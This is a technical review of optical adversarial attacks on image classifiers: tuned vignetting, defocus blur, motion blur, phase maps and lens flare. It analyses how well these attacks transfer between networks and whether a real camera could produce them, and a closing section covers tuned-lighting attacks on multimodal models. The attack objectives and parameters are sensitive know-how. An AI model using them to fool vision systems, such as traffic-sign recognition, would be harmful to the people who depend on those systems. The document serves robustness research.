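The tilt factor describes a camera that does not face the scene squarely. The angle τ is the amount of tilt and χ its direction, and u and v are the pixel's coordinates measured from the centre:

$$T = \cos\tau \left(1 + \frac{\tan\tau}{f}\,(u \sin\chi - v\cos\chi)^2\right)$$

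Because of the square, this printed version changes opposite sides of the picture equally. A real tilt would normally leave one side darker than the other.

The radial-isotropic form of AVA tunes only 1/f, α, τ and χ. Apart from the effect of tilt, it darkens all pixels at the same distance from the centre equally. Its objective also rewards a long focal length and penalises α, both of which discourage strong vignetting. The attack takes 40 steps, and 1/f and α can each change by 0.0125 per step, which is just enough to reach their limit of 0.5. The tilt angles have a limit of 30 degrees but change by only 0.01 radians per step, so they can't get past 23 degrees.

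On the DEV images, this attack fooled ResNet50 9.36% of the time, DenseNet121 13.07%, EfficientNet-B0 14.95% and MobileNetV2 20.68%. Tian and colleagues don't report how often ordinary vignetting fools the same networks, so the darkening alone may account for part of this modest success. A looser limit on α raised the success rate.

### Vignetting with a free matrix

The radial-anisotropic form lets the attacker set every entry of G separately. Tian and colleagues wanted the middle of the picture to keep its natural falloff, G₀ = 1 − αR, and the darker outer region to carry most of the attack. They therefore treat G as a landscape in which each entry is a height. The pixels at one chosen height z form a closed curve, which is a level set, and the curve moves whenever the attack changes G. A penalty discourages changes inside it:

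$$\max_{G,\,P}\; J - \lambda_g \big\|(G - G_0)\odot H(G)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda_f |f| - \lambda_\alpha |\alpha|$$

P stands for the four physical numbers, the λ factors are all 1, and H is a step function that is supposed to pick out the inside of the curve.

It is unclear how much of the picture this protects. Tian and colleagues set z to 1.0 and define the inside as the pixels where G is above z. Natural falloff never exceeds 1, so by that definition the inside is empty when the attack begins. The printed objective applies H to G without subtracting z. Since G is positive almost everywhere, the penalty would cover nearly the whole picture if H is a standard step function. In either case, the penalty is not a hard limit, so the attack can still change the middle if doing so raises the loss enough.

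A free matrix can also add ordinary brightness noise, which blur can't. On a wall where every pixel has a value of 200, factors of 0.99 and 1.01 at neighbouring pixels give 198 and 202. One step of 0.0125 changes such a pixel by 2.5 levels, and 40 steps in the same direction would change it by half its value.

The success rate on ResNet50 rises from 9.36% to 96.77%, and the other three networks fail more than 98% of the time. Tian and colleagues ran both forms on two collections of smaller pictures as well, which gives a rough test of whether the number of matrix entries matters:

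| Images (ResNet50) | Size in pixels | Entries in G | Four numbers | Free matrix | MI-FGSM noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 6.17% | 35.95% | 80.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 21.56% | 69.44% | 91.16% |
| DEV | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 9.36% | 96.77% | 99.78% |

The attack's success rate rises steeply with image size when it uses the free matrix, but not when it uses four numbers. Image size is probably not the whole explanation, because the datasets also differ in their number of categories and in how the networks were trained, and noise attacks also get stronger down the table.

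Tian and colleagues say the free matrix gives better image quality than noise attacks do. For ResNet50, both of their automatic measures, BRISQUE and NIQE, support this on the two smaller datasets but not on DEV. Lower scores are better on both measures, and on DEV MI-FGSM scored 20.93 and 39.42, compared with 21.33 and 46.92 for AVA.

### Aberrations, from a few coefficients to a full phase map

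Defocus is one of many ways in which a lens can fail to bring light to a point. Optical designers describe these faults, called aberrations, by the shape of the wavefront that leaves the lens. They write its error W as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials Z_j, each with its own coefficient c_j. The point spread function follows from W by a Fourier transform F:

$$W = \sum_j c_j Z_j, \qquad \text{PSF} = \Big|F\big(P\,e^{2\pi i W/\lambda}\big)\Big|^2$$

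In this formula, P is 1 inside the aperture and 0 outside, and λ is the wavelength of the light. Defocus is shaped like a shallow bowl and is proportional to 2ρ² − 1, where ρ is the distance from the centre of the aperture. Astigmatism is saddle-shaped, and coma gives each point of light a tail like a comet's. Each has its own coefficient, which sets its amount.

Every step from the coefficients to the picture is smooth, so an attacker can tune the coefficients by gradient. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* (2025) used this method to find the worst blur that a lens could give a classifier. The attacker controls only a short list of numbers, and an optical engineer can read the result as a description of a lens. *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects the method to manufacturing. Tolerances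 matter commercially because makers test each finished camera against limits on its aberrations and scrap those that fail (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025). A worst-case search within those limits would show whether a camera that passed could still mislead a classifier.

Müller and colleagues also tested more than 70 vision models on aberrations modelled on 100 real lenses, without tuning the aberrations to fool the models. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) likewise simulates chromatic aberration, in which a lens focuses each colour slightly differently, using fixed blur kernels that are not optimised against a classifier.

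Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, go to the other extreme and tune the wavefront point by point. Their attack uses a spatial light modulator, a computer-controlled panel that delays light by a different amount at each of its 224 by 224 pixels. A circular aperture that filled the panel would cover about 39,000 of them. The attack minimises the change in the picture and maximises the classifier's loss:

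$$\min_{\phi}\; \lambda\,\big\|\hat{X}_\phi - X\big\|_2 - J\big(C(\hat{X}_\phi),\, y\big)$$

Here φ is the pattern of delays, and λ is now a weight that starts high to keep the change small. If the attack fails, Kim and colleagues divide λ by ten and try again.

In simulation, on the same 1,000 images that AdvBokeh used, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 0.896 to 0.334 and VGG16's from 0.840 to 0.260. The attacked images stayed close to the originals, with a PSNR of 34 decibels for ResNet50. Random patterns that changed the images by about as much left ResNet50's accuracy at 0.894, so having many free parameters does not by itself lower accuracy.

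Kim and colleagues also compared their tuned pattern with spherical aberration, defocus and astigmatism, using ten real objects on an optical bench. They matched the strengths so that the pictures had similar SSIM. The tuned pattern fooled both ResNet50 and VGG16 on all ten objects. Each ordinary aberration fooled ResNet50 on none and VGG16 on one, although its delays covered about six times the range of the tuned pattern's. This is the closest thing to a matched comparison between one optical setting and thousands, but they did not tune the ordinary aberrations against the classifier, so the test cannot separate the effect of having more settings from that of tuning.

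### Flare, exposure and dirt

Flare adds light to the picture, so it can mark even a plain surface. In *Adversarial lens flares* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues chose a ready-made flare and tuned its position until it landed on a traffic sign and made a classifier misread the sign, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. *GhostImage* (2020) uses a projector to send patterns into the camera through the faint extra images that reflections inside a lens produce.

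The attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* uses two scratches, each defined by its angle and its offset from the centre of the lens. A bright light such as a headlamp turns a scratch into a streak. The scratch is so close to the lens that it is far out of focus, and the diameter of its circle of confusion sets the length of the streak. The attacker tunes the four numbers with a gradient-free search of 100 trials per case. In simulation on recorded driving scenes, this moved a vehicle's estimated position up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. That is a large effect for four numbers, but the targets were networks that estimate distance, and shifting a distance estimate is much easier than causing a wrong label.

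*AdvLensPolluter* (2025) also imitates an ordinary fault, dirt on the lens. It reports a drop of more than 60% in the detection of chosen objects, such as stop signs, with little effect on others.

Exposure attacks brighten or darken the picture. Tian and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Cheng and colleagues on retinal photographs. In the simplest physical case, the attacker controls a single exposure value for the whole picture. If the attacker can set a different exposure at each pixel, the attack uses a matrix of brightness factors, which is mathematically the same as AVA's free matrix and has as little to do with a real shutter.

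### Does success follow the number of values?

Within each study, attacks with more freedom to alter the image succeeded more often. The table shows that this relation is weaker across studies. For ABBA and AVA, the last column gives the share of attacks that succeed. For the other two attacks, it gives the share of the classifier's accuracy that the attack removes. AdvBokeh's share is measured from the accuracy left after natural blur.

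| Attack | Values tuned | What one value affects | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, four numbers | 4 | Whole picture | ResNet50 | 9.4% |
| ABBA, one kernel and movement | 16 | Whole picture | Inception v3 | 62.4% |
| ABBA, object and background | 32 | One region | Inception v3 | 65.6% |
| Phase map, Kim and colleagues | up to about 39,000 | Whole picture | ResNet50 | 62.7% |
| AVA, free matrix | about 50,000 | One pixel | ResNet50 | 96.8% |
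| AdvBokeh gda, final version (2023) | 50,176 | Mainly the area around one pixel | ResNet50 | 94.7% |
| ABBA, free kernels | about 1.25 million | One pixel | Inception v3 | 89.2% |

In the table, what one value affects predicts an attack's result better than the number of values does. The phase map has thousands of times as many values as ABBA's single kernel but does about equally well. Both apply one blur pattern to the entire picture, so neither can blur some parts differently from others. The three attacks that control pixels more or less separately all reach about 90% or more.

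Attacks that tune only a few values can also succeed when the task is easy or the budget is large. *ADVFilter* (Zhang, 2022) warped the light's path with 16 control points and reached success rates of up to 90%, though this was on handwritten digits. A version of ABBA that tunes only the two numbers describing a camera's movement fooled Inception v3 on 85.3% of a set of simulated cars.

Depth-map tuning is similar to the free matrix in that both set one value per pixel and remove nearly all of ResNet50's accuracy. In a correct lens simulation, a depth value would give less control than a free kernel, because it can only change the size of a disk, while a free kernel has 14 adjustable weights. AdvBokeh's success with depth changes of 0.0003 is even more surprising given that AVA is allowed to change each factor by up to 0.5. This is another reason to suspect that the neural renderer amplifies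 the changes.

Attacks with more local control are usually harder to reproduce with a real camera. Someone could build a lens that matches a four-parameter vignetting model, or shake a camera to produce the blur from a single movement. But no lens produces a separate brightness factor for each pixel, and no solid surface has the jagged depths of a gda map. The phase map is an exception because a light modulator can set thousands of values, though it is laboratory equipment and not part of an ordinary camera.

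Differences in budget make the attacks harder to rank. In the final version of AdvBokeh, the smoothed attack has fewer independent depth changes than the plain one but does almost as well, with a much larger budget. An attacker can evidently make up for having fewer independent changes by making larger ones. To separate these two effects, a researcher could keep the renderer, the classifier and the budget fixed and tune depth changes on progressively coarser grids, from 224 by 224 values down to a single value for the whole background. Changing that single value would move the background nearer or farther as one piece, which someone could do in a real scene.

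## How well do these examples transfer between classifiers?

In a transfer test, researchers make pictures to fool one classifier, the source, and then try them on another, the target. Pictures made by AdvBokeh, ABBA and AVA fool the target much less often than they fool the source. The size of the gap depends on how researchers count errors, because even untuned blur causes errors.

### The natural-blur baseline

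Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial pictures that the target misclassifies:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(C(\hat{I}_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

N is the number of pictures and C is the target classifier. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when C misclassifies a picture and 0 otherwise. This includes pictures that C would have misclassified without an attack.

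For defocus blur, most of the errors come from the classifier's existing mistakes and from ordinary blur. In AdvBokeh's final version (2023), VGG misclassifies 11.0% of the sharp photographs, 19.3% of the pictures with ordinary rendered blur, 30.5% of the gda pictures made on ResNet50 and 31.6% of the bg-gda pictures. Compared with ordinary blur, the attack therefore adds 11.2 percentage points to the error rate under gda and 12.3 under bg-gda.

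Natural blur is the right baseline because the renderer makes it without using any classifier. Errors that also occur on an unattacked CoCNet picture are not evidence that anything learned from ResNet50 carried over to VGG.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives a net loss. If the attack made VGG misclassify 130 images that it had got right under natural blur, but corrected 18 others, the net loss would be 112 images, or 11.2 points. Huang and colleagues report only total accuracy, so the number of newly misclassified images may be somewhat higher than the net loss.

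### AdvBokeh's twelve pairs

Huang and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of four networks and tested them on the other three. The table shows how much more accuracy was lost in the final version than with natural blur, in percentage points.

| Source | Target | gda | sm-gda | bg-gda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VGG | 11.2 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet | 11.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
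| ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| VGG | ResNet50 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| VGG | DenseNet | 8.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| VGG | MobileNetV2 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| DenseNet | ResNet50 | 15.2 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
| DenseNet | VGG | 11.6 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| DenseNet | MobileNetV2 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | VGG | 13.1 | 10.3 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet | 8.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
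| **Mean of the 12 pairs** | | 11.5 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| **White-box mean** | | 79.8 | 78.8 | 80.4 |

On average, gda removes 11.5 points on a network it was not made for, about a seventh of what it removes in the white-box case. Without the correction for natural blur, the average loss would be 18.8 points and the attack would look much more transferable than it is.

Transfer also depends on direction. Pictures made on DenseNet lower ResNet50's accuracy by 15.2 points, while pictures made on ResNet50 lower DenseNet's by 11.4. DenseNet is the most accurate of the four networks on sharp images. Pictures made on it also transfer best on average, and it is the hardest network to fool with pictures made on the others.

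Sm-gda transfers worse than gda in all 12 pairs of classifiers, although Huang and colleagues write that both sm-gda and bg-gda transfer better than gda. A weaker attack on the source classifier can't explain much of this gap, because sm-gda is only one point behind gda in the white-box case but its transfer is more than a quarter lower.

The claim does hold for bg-gda, which transfers better than gda in all 12 pairs. The advantage is small, between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and bg-gda has twice the budget. The first version of AdvBokeh (2021) allows a comparison at equal budgets with dp-gda, a depth-weighted variant that also concentrates the changes in the background. On the three targets tested with pictures from ResNet50, dp-gda lowers accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points more than gda. This comparison isn't conclusive because the two versions use different renderers, but the larger budget is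 the simplest explanation for bg-gda's advantage.

### The first version's comparison with recolouring

In the 2021 preprint, Huang and colleagues describe a "high level of transferability", which the 2023 paper reduces to "a certain degree". The preprint's results, all for pictures made on ResNet50, support the more modest wording:

| First version (2021), accuracy | VGG | DenseNet | MobileNetV2 |
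|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp image | 0.890 | 0.946 | 0.885 |
| Natural blur from DebsNet | 0.577 | 0.676 | 0.565 |
| gda | 0.523 | 0.606 | 0.512 |
| ColorFool | 0.698 | 0.838 | 0.566 |
| ACE | 0.545 | 0.741 | 0.453 |

With the same source and targets, gda lowers accuracy beyond natural blur by an average of 5.9 points in the first version and 11.6 points in the final one. The gap is narrower as a share of the accuracy left after natural blur, at 9.7% and 14.0%, because DebsNet's blur had already caused so many errors.

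Huang and colleagues conclude that AdvBokeh transfers better than ColorFool and ACE, the two recolouring attacks. Even without any correction, this is wrong for MobileNetV2, where accuracy is 0.453 under ACE and 0.512 under gda. The other comparisons mostly reflect the effect of the renderer, because unattacked DebsNet pictures already give lower accuracy than ColorFool on all three targets and than ACE on DenseNet.

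ColorFool and ACE start from sharp photographs, so their losses are measured against accuracy on those photographs. ACE lowers the three targets' accuracy by 32.7 points on average and ColorFool by 20.6, both far more than gda's 5.9. The ACE and ColorFool figures may overstate how well the attacks transfer, because recolouring an image at random would also cause some errors. A proper comparison would subtract the effect of untuned colour changes of similar strength, just as natural blur is subtracted for AdvBokeh.

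### Motion blur and its missing baseline

At first sight, ABBA, the motion-blur attack by Guo and colleagues, seems to transfer more successfully. The table gives success rates for pictures made on Inception v3. It includes DIM, a noise attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient.

| Attack made on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception |
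|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, object and background | 65.6% | 31.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| ABBA, free kernel at every pixel | 89.2% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| Plain defocus blur | 30.0% | 16.8% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, one step (FGSM) | 79.6% | 35.9% | 30.6% | 42.1% |
| Noise with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 97.8% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 47.7% |
| Noise with random resizing (DIM) | 98.3% | 73.8% | 67.8% | 71.6% |

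The version that looks like motion uses one kernel for the object and one for the background, and it transfers worse here than even one-step noise. The free-kernel version beats momentum noise and comes close to DIM, but its pictures look like noise. So Guo and colleagues' claim that their blur transfers better than noise attacks does not hold for the realistic version on undefended networks, though they also tested defended ones.

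Errors on the original photographs explain little of ABBA's success. Another blur attack in the same experiment fooled Inception-ResNet v2 on only 0.5% of the images and the other two targets on less than 4%, so the networks' ordinary errors can't account for more than that. Ordinary motion blur matters much more. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues ran a version in which the object and background move at constant speed, so every kernel weight is equal:

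| | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Constant-speed motion blur | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Difference, in points | 28.9 | 10.3 | 11.5 |

ABBA therefore keeps about two thirds of its success on the two other networks when the kernel weights are not tuned. Constant-speed blur is not fully equivalent to natural blur, because the attack still sets how far and in which direction each region moves. Subtracting its success rate from ABBA's isolates the effect of tuning the weights but leaves out any transfer that comes from tuning the movement.

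Guo and colleagues describe plain defocus as having a fixed kernel size, so the blurred pictures should be the same whichever network is the source. But plain defocus fools Inception v3 on 30.0% of images when Inception v3 is the source and on only 18.7% when Inception v4 is, so the pictures must have differed. The program may have increased the blur only until the source network failed, which would leave many pictures less blurred than the stated kernel size implies. If so, the plain defocus figures understate how often a fixed, heavy blur fools the target networks.

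ABBA's transfer rate also varies with the source network. Across all 12 source-target pairs of the four networks, it ranges from 29.7% to 44.2% and averages 36.6%, compared with a white-box average of 71.3%. These results are for images blurred in software, and transfer falls sharply when a moving camera produces the blur.

### Vignetting and a weak noise attack

The paper on AVA, the vignetting attack, gives different transfer rates in its text and its table. In the text, Tian and colleagues write that pictures made on ResNet50 from the DEV images fool EfficientNet, DenseNet and MobileNet at rates of 37.21%, 40.75% and 40.89%. The table gives 20.27%, 21.59% and 23.97%. The image-quality scores differ too, so the text may describe another run. The table is the safer source because its quality scores match those in the white-box results.

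| Attack made on ResNet50, DEV images | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, four numbers | 9.36% | 3.32% | 4.10% | 4.11% |
| AVA, free matrix | 96.77% | 20.27% | 21.59% | 23.97% |
| MI-FGSM noise | 99.78% | 13.29% | 16.50% | 12.81% |
| Recolouring (cAdv) | 81.59% | 28.35% | 34.33% | 32.31% |

The free matrix transfers better than momentum noise in 11 of the 12 pairs on these images, although it is slightly weaker on the source network. The recolouring attack cAdv transfers better than AVA in all 12. Tian and colleagues report no result for ordinary vignetting, but the version with four numbers, which gives a rough idea of its effect, fools the other networks only 3% to 4% of the time. Most of the free matrix's transfer therefore probably comes from finer brightness changes that real vignetting doesn't produce.

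AVA's lead over noise depends on an unusually low transfer rate for the noise attack, MI-FGSM. Tian and colleagues report that MI-FGSM succeeded 12.81% of the time when transferred from ResNet50 to MobileNetV2. Wang and colleagues measured 53.4% for the same architectures, about four times as high. They also used 1,000 ImageNet-like images and allowed changes of 16 brightness levels per pixel.

The two papers count errors differently, but this explains only part of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues' measure includes images that MobileNetV2 gets wrong without an attack, which would be about 11.5% of images if their network is as accurate as the one in AdvBokeh's tests. Tian and colleagues evidently exclude such images, since one of their noise attacks fools MobileNetV2 only 0.12% of the time. Accounting for this difference still leaves a gap of about 30 percentage points. The most likely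 reason is a smaller noise budget.

Wang and colleagues found incomplete comparisons throughout the research on transfer. When they ran attacks under common settings, several newer methods did worse than older ones that their designers had left out of the comparison. Showing that blur or vignetting transfers better than noise requires comparing it with a strong noise attack with a stated budget, and correcting for the errors that the same effect causes when it isn't tuned.

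### Fitting the source too closely

AdvBokeh may transfer weakly partly because its projected gradient descent takes repeated steps without momentum. I-FGSM, the closest noise attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, does the same. It had the lowest average success of the gradient methods they compared, because it fits the source network too closely. The table gives success rates, as defined above, for noise made on ResNet50.

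| Noise attack | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and gradient smoothing (TIM) | 97.8% | 57.9% | 46.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| Random changes and transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

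Repeating the step doubles success on the source network, ResNet50, but lowers it on every other network. Each new gradient fits the picture to details of ResNet50 that other networks don't share. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so a direction that helps only briefly has less influence. OPS computes gradients on many randomly changed and transformed copies of the picture, which favours changes that still work when the details vary.

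AdvBokeh and repeated-step noise produce fairly similar raw error rates on VGG, but AdvBokeh seems to add fewer errors beyond the baseline. In the final version, VGG misclassifies 30.5% of the gda pictures made on ResNet50, 11.2 points more than with natural blur. It misclassifies 36.5% of the I-FGSM pictures, about 25.5 points more than for sharp images if Wang and colleagues' VGG also gets 11% of those wrong. The comparison is rough, since the two studies may use different trained copies of VGG and there is no agreed way to match a depth budget to a pixel budget.

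Neither version of AdvBokeh combines the depth attack with momentum or random transformations. Both would be easy to add because the attack already computes a gradient for the depth map at every step. It could carry gradients forward from earlier steps or average them over resized copies of the rendered picture. The 11.5 points come from a basic attack on the depth map, and a stronger one might transfer considerably better.

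### Why gradient smoothing helps some noise attacks

The smoothing in sm-gda resembles that of TI-BIM, the attack on pixels designed to improve transfer. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, developed TI-BIM from the observation that classifiers base their answers on different regions of a picture. Noise tuned to one classifier may therefore fall in places that matter less to another. To make the noise less dependent on exact positions, they maximise the loss over many shifted copies of the picture at once:

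$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here T_ij shifts the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights w_ij are smaller for larger shifts. Shifts of up to 7 pixels each way give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each at every step would be slow.

Dong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a small shift of the picture leaves the gradient at each pixel position nearly unchanged. The chain rule moves each copy's gradient back by the amount of its shift. Adding up these displaced copies of one gradient is the same as blurring it with a kernel W made from the weights:

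$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x J\big) = W * \nabla_x J$$

Each step then requires only one gradient, and the resulting noise is visibly smoother. Kernels that give less weight to larger shifts worked better than a uniform average.

The formula assumes that the gradient stays in place when the picture shifts, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a classifier is most sensitive to a dog's eye at column 100. If the picture moves three columns to the right, a classifier that ignores position will be most sensitive at column 103. Moving that gradient back three columns returns the peak to 100. All 225 copies are then identical, and their average is the original gradient with no smoothing. Dong and colleagues showed that the loss changes little under shifts of up to 10 pixels, but this doesn't show that the gradient stays in place. The formula may work for a different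 reason, such as a general advantage of smooth noise.

The large improvements Dong and colleagues report are against defended classifiers, which rely on different regions from ordinary ones. They used a smaller kernel, 7 by 7 instead of 15 by 15, for attacks between undefended networks, on the grounds that these rely on similar regions. Later results show little benefit there:

- In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding smoothing to momentum noise made on ResNet50 left success on VGG unchanged. It raised success by 1.5 points on Inception v3 and 0.8 on ViT, and lowered it by 3 to 9 points on the other four undefended targets.
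- In Guo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3 pictures, smoothing raised success by 5.3 points on Inception v4 and 1.5 on Inception-ResNet v2, but lowered it by 3.1 on Xception.
- In Tian and colleagues' tests on the DEV images, smoothing lowered the success of momentum noise in all 12 pairs.

AdvBokeh's transfer tests also use only undefended networks, so sm-gda's weak transfer is less surprising than Huang and colleagues' claim would suggest. In the first version, sm-gda has 80 times the budget of gda, yet both attacks leave the same average accuracy on the three targets, 0.547.

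### Smoothing on the wrong side of the renderer

sm-gda also differs from a translation-invariant attack in what it smooths. Dong and colleagues' argument concerns shifted pictures, so it applies to the gradient with respect to the pixels. sm-gda smooths the gradient or the change in the depth map, after the calculation has passed back through the renderer. Shifting a depth map without shifting the photograph would place the dog's depth on the wall beside it, which is not the situation the argument describes.

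A closer equivalent would smooth the classifier's pixel gradient first and then pass the result back through the renderer to the depth map:

$$g_D = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{I}}{\partial D}\right)^{\!\top} \left(W * \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat{I}}\right)$$

The attack would follow the sign of the depth gradient, g_D. The depth changes could still be jagged, because a smooth pixel gradient may not produce a smooth depth gradient when it is passed back through the renderer. The experiment would test whether smoothing the pixel gradient improves transfer without also removing fine patterns from the depth map.

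Those fine patterns may instead matter because all four networks receive pictures from the same renderer. If jagged depth changes disrupt the renderer and damage the picture generally, every network will make more errors, whichever one supplied the gradient. Smoothing would reduce that shared damage, so the attack would transfer less well even if it still fooled the source network.

If random changes to the depth map, within the same budget, lowered accuracy by several points on every network, that part of the 11.5-point loss would not depend on anything learned from the source classifier. If they had almost no effect, the transfer would have to come from weaknesses that the classifiers share. Kim and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their phase map and found that random patterns caused almost no loss, but their optical system has no trained renderer that the patterns could disrupt.

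### Do the networks fail in the same place?

Guo and colleagues looked for shared weaknesses directly. For each adversarial picture they searched for a map M that marks the smallest, smoothest region responsible for the error:

$$\min_{M}\; C_y\big(M \odot X_{adv} + (1-M) \odot X\big) + \lambda_1\|M\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\text{TV}(M)$$

C_y is the classifier's score for the correct label. The first term favors a mixture of the attacked picture X_adv and the original X that the classifier gets wrong. The second keeps the marked region small, and the third, total variation, penalizes ragged edges. The researchers computed a map for each of four networks and measured how closely the maps agreed.

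The maps agreed more for ABBA than for one-step or momentum noise, and pictures whose maps agreed more closely tended to transfer better. This fits the idea that blur removes details that several networks need, while noise exploits features specific to one network. ABBA also transferred better than both noise attacks in this analysis, which used a different implementation of those attacks from Guo and colleagues' main comparison. In the main comparison, though, both noise attacks transferred better than ABBA from Inception v3 to the three undefended targets. The explanation therefore accounts for an advantage that the main results don't show, and agreement between maps could as easily be a result of transfer as a cause.

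Nobody appears to have computed such maps for AdvBokeh. They would be informative for bg-gda, which changes depth only in the background. If the maps traced several networks' failures to the same background region, the attack would be removing context they all use. If the maps instead marked the sharp subject, the renderer would be spreading the change beyond the altered part of the depth map.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

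AdvBokeh's tests cover only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Many later systems use vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compare them with one another. Simple attacks transfer less well between the two types. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, repeated-step noise made on ResNet50 fooled the transformer ViT 7.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the convolutional network VGG-16. OPS raised the figure for ViT to 90.6%, so a different architecture does not reliably protect against a well-designed attack.

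These results don't predict how a transformer would respond to adversarial bokeh. Noise adds a pattern that may affect one type of network more than another, while blur removes detail. A transformer would also need its own natural-blur baseline, because background blur may reduce its accuracy more or less than ResNet50's.

The closest tests on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, concern lighting. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) relit photographs either at random or in a way tuned to cause errors. It tested five systems built on CLIP-type image encoders, which learn by matching pictures with captions. The table gives their scores on questions about the photographs.

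| Model | Original | Random lighting | Tuned lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 69.04 | 63.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 69.19 | 61.60 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 66.37 | 53.93 |
| BLIP-2 with CLIP encoder | 75.10 | 67.40 | 60.93 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP encoder | 74.96 | 69.50 | 62.01 |

Random lighting serves as a baseline, like natural blur. It lowers scores by 5.9 points on average, and tuning the lighting lowers them by another 7.9. For LLaVA-1.5, random lighting causes a larger loss than tuning adds, while for OpenFlamingo tuning adds more than three times the loss from random lighting. OpenFlamingo loses the most whether or not the loss from random lighting is subtracted, but LLaVA-1.5 has the second-largest total loss and the smallest loss from tuning. All five systems date from 2023 or early 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

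*When Surfaces Lie*, from March 2026, concludes that vision-language models remain vulnerable to structured distortions as well as to added noise, but its distortions imitate wrinkles rather than defocus blur. No published study appears to have tested an optimised defocus attack on vision transformers, CLIP-type models or current multimodal models, so its transfer to them is unmeasured.

A researcher could first test newer models without access to their gradients by submitting AdvBokeh's existing pictures, along with the sharp and naturally blurred versions, and counting the images that a model gets right with natural blur but wrong after the attack. Multimodal models would need a fixed list of labels to choose from. Otherwise a model might call a Siberian husky a "dog" in one picture and a "husky" in the next, and the researcher would have to decide whether the blur had caused an error or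 only a vaguer answer.

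## Can a real camera produce these images?

AdvBokeh rendered all its images in software and passed them directly to the classifier, so the attack used no lens. How much this matters depends on what the attacker controls.

### Files, software and lenses

An attacker who edits a finished file can add blur without a camera, using the photograph, a depth map, a renderer and the gradients of the target classifier or a substitute. They also need a way to submit the result. AdvBokeh tests this situation. The same attacker could add pixel noise instead, so the main reason to choose blur is to disguise the attack. A forensic check may still detect it. *Seeing Through the Blur* (2025) detects deepfakes by their defocus, because blur in a manipulated photograph often doesn't follow the distance of the objects as it does in a real one.

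An attacker who controls the blurring software can alter a picture after the sensor captures it and before the camera saves it. Huang and colleagues point out that optical bokeh requires a large aperture and usually an expensive camera, whereas phones compute it. Someone who tampered with a phone's portrait mode could replace its depth map with a tuned one, and the phone would output the altered picture as usual. They would need gradients from the phone's own renderer, or from a network that imitates it, and enough time for dozens of rounds of computation per picture. Neither version of AdvBokeh tests this on a phone. An attacker with that much access could also change the pixels directly. Guo and colleagues say an attacker could carry out their motion-blur attack by tampering with either the image-processing software or the camera hardware.

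An attacker who can reach only the lens or the camera has the hardest task. They can change the settings, move the camera or put something in the path of the light, but they can't set individual pixels. They also have to act before the exposure, without knowing exactly what the picture will contain.

### Why no real scene matches a tuned depth map

Suppose the plain attack, gda, has altered the depth map of a flat wall 4 m away, photographed with the 50 mm lens from the earlier example. In a 224-pixel picture, each pixel covers a square of wall about 12.5 mm wide. If the depth scale covers 10 metres evenly, the final version's budget lets each square move up to 3 mm forward or back. Neighbouring squares can move in opposite directions, so the altered map can represent a wall of small tiles with steps of up to 6 mm between them.

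The wall in the photograph has no such steps, and building a wall with them would not reproduce the attack. A 3 mm shift barely changes real blur, so apart from the shadows on the tiles, the photograph would look almost the same.

The smoothed attack allows larger depth changes, up to 8 cm on the same scale in the final version. Moving a real object back by that much, from 4 m to 4.08 m, barely changes its blur but makes it look 2% smaller, so an object 100 pixels wide shrinks by 2 pixels. AdvBokeh changes the blur without changing the object's size, which no movement toward or away from a camera can do.

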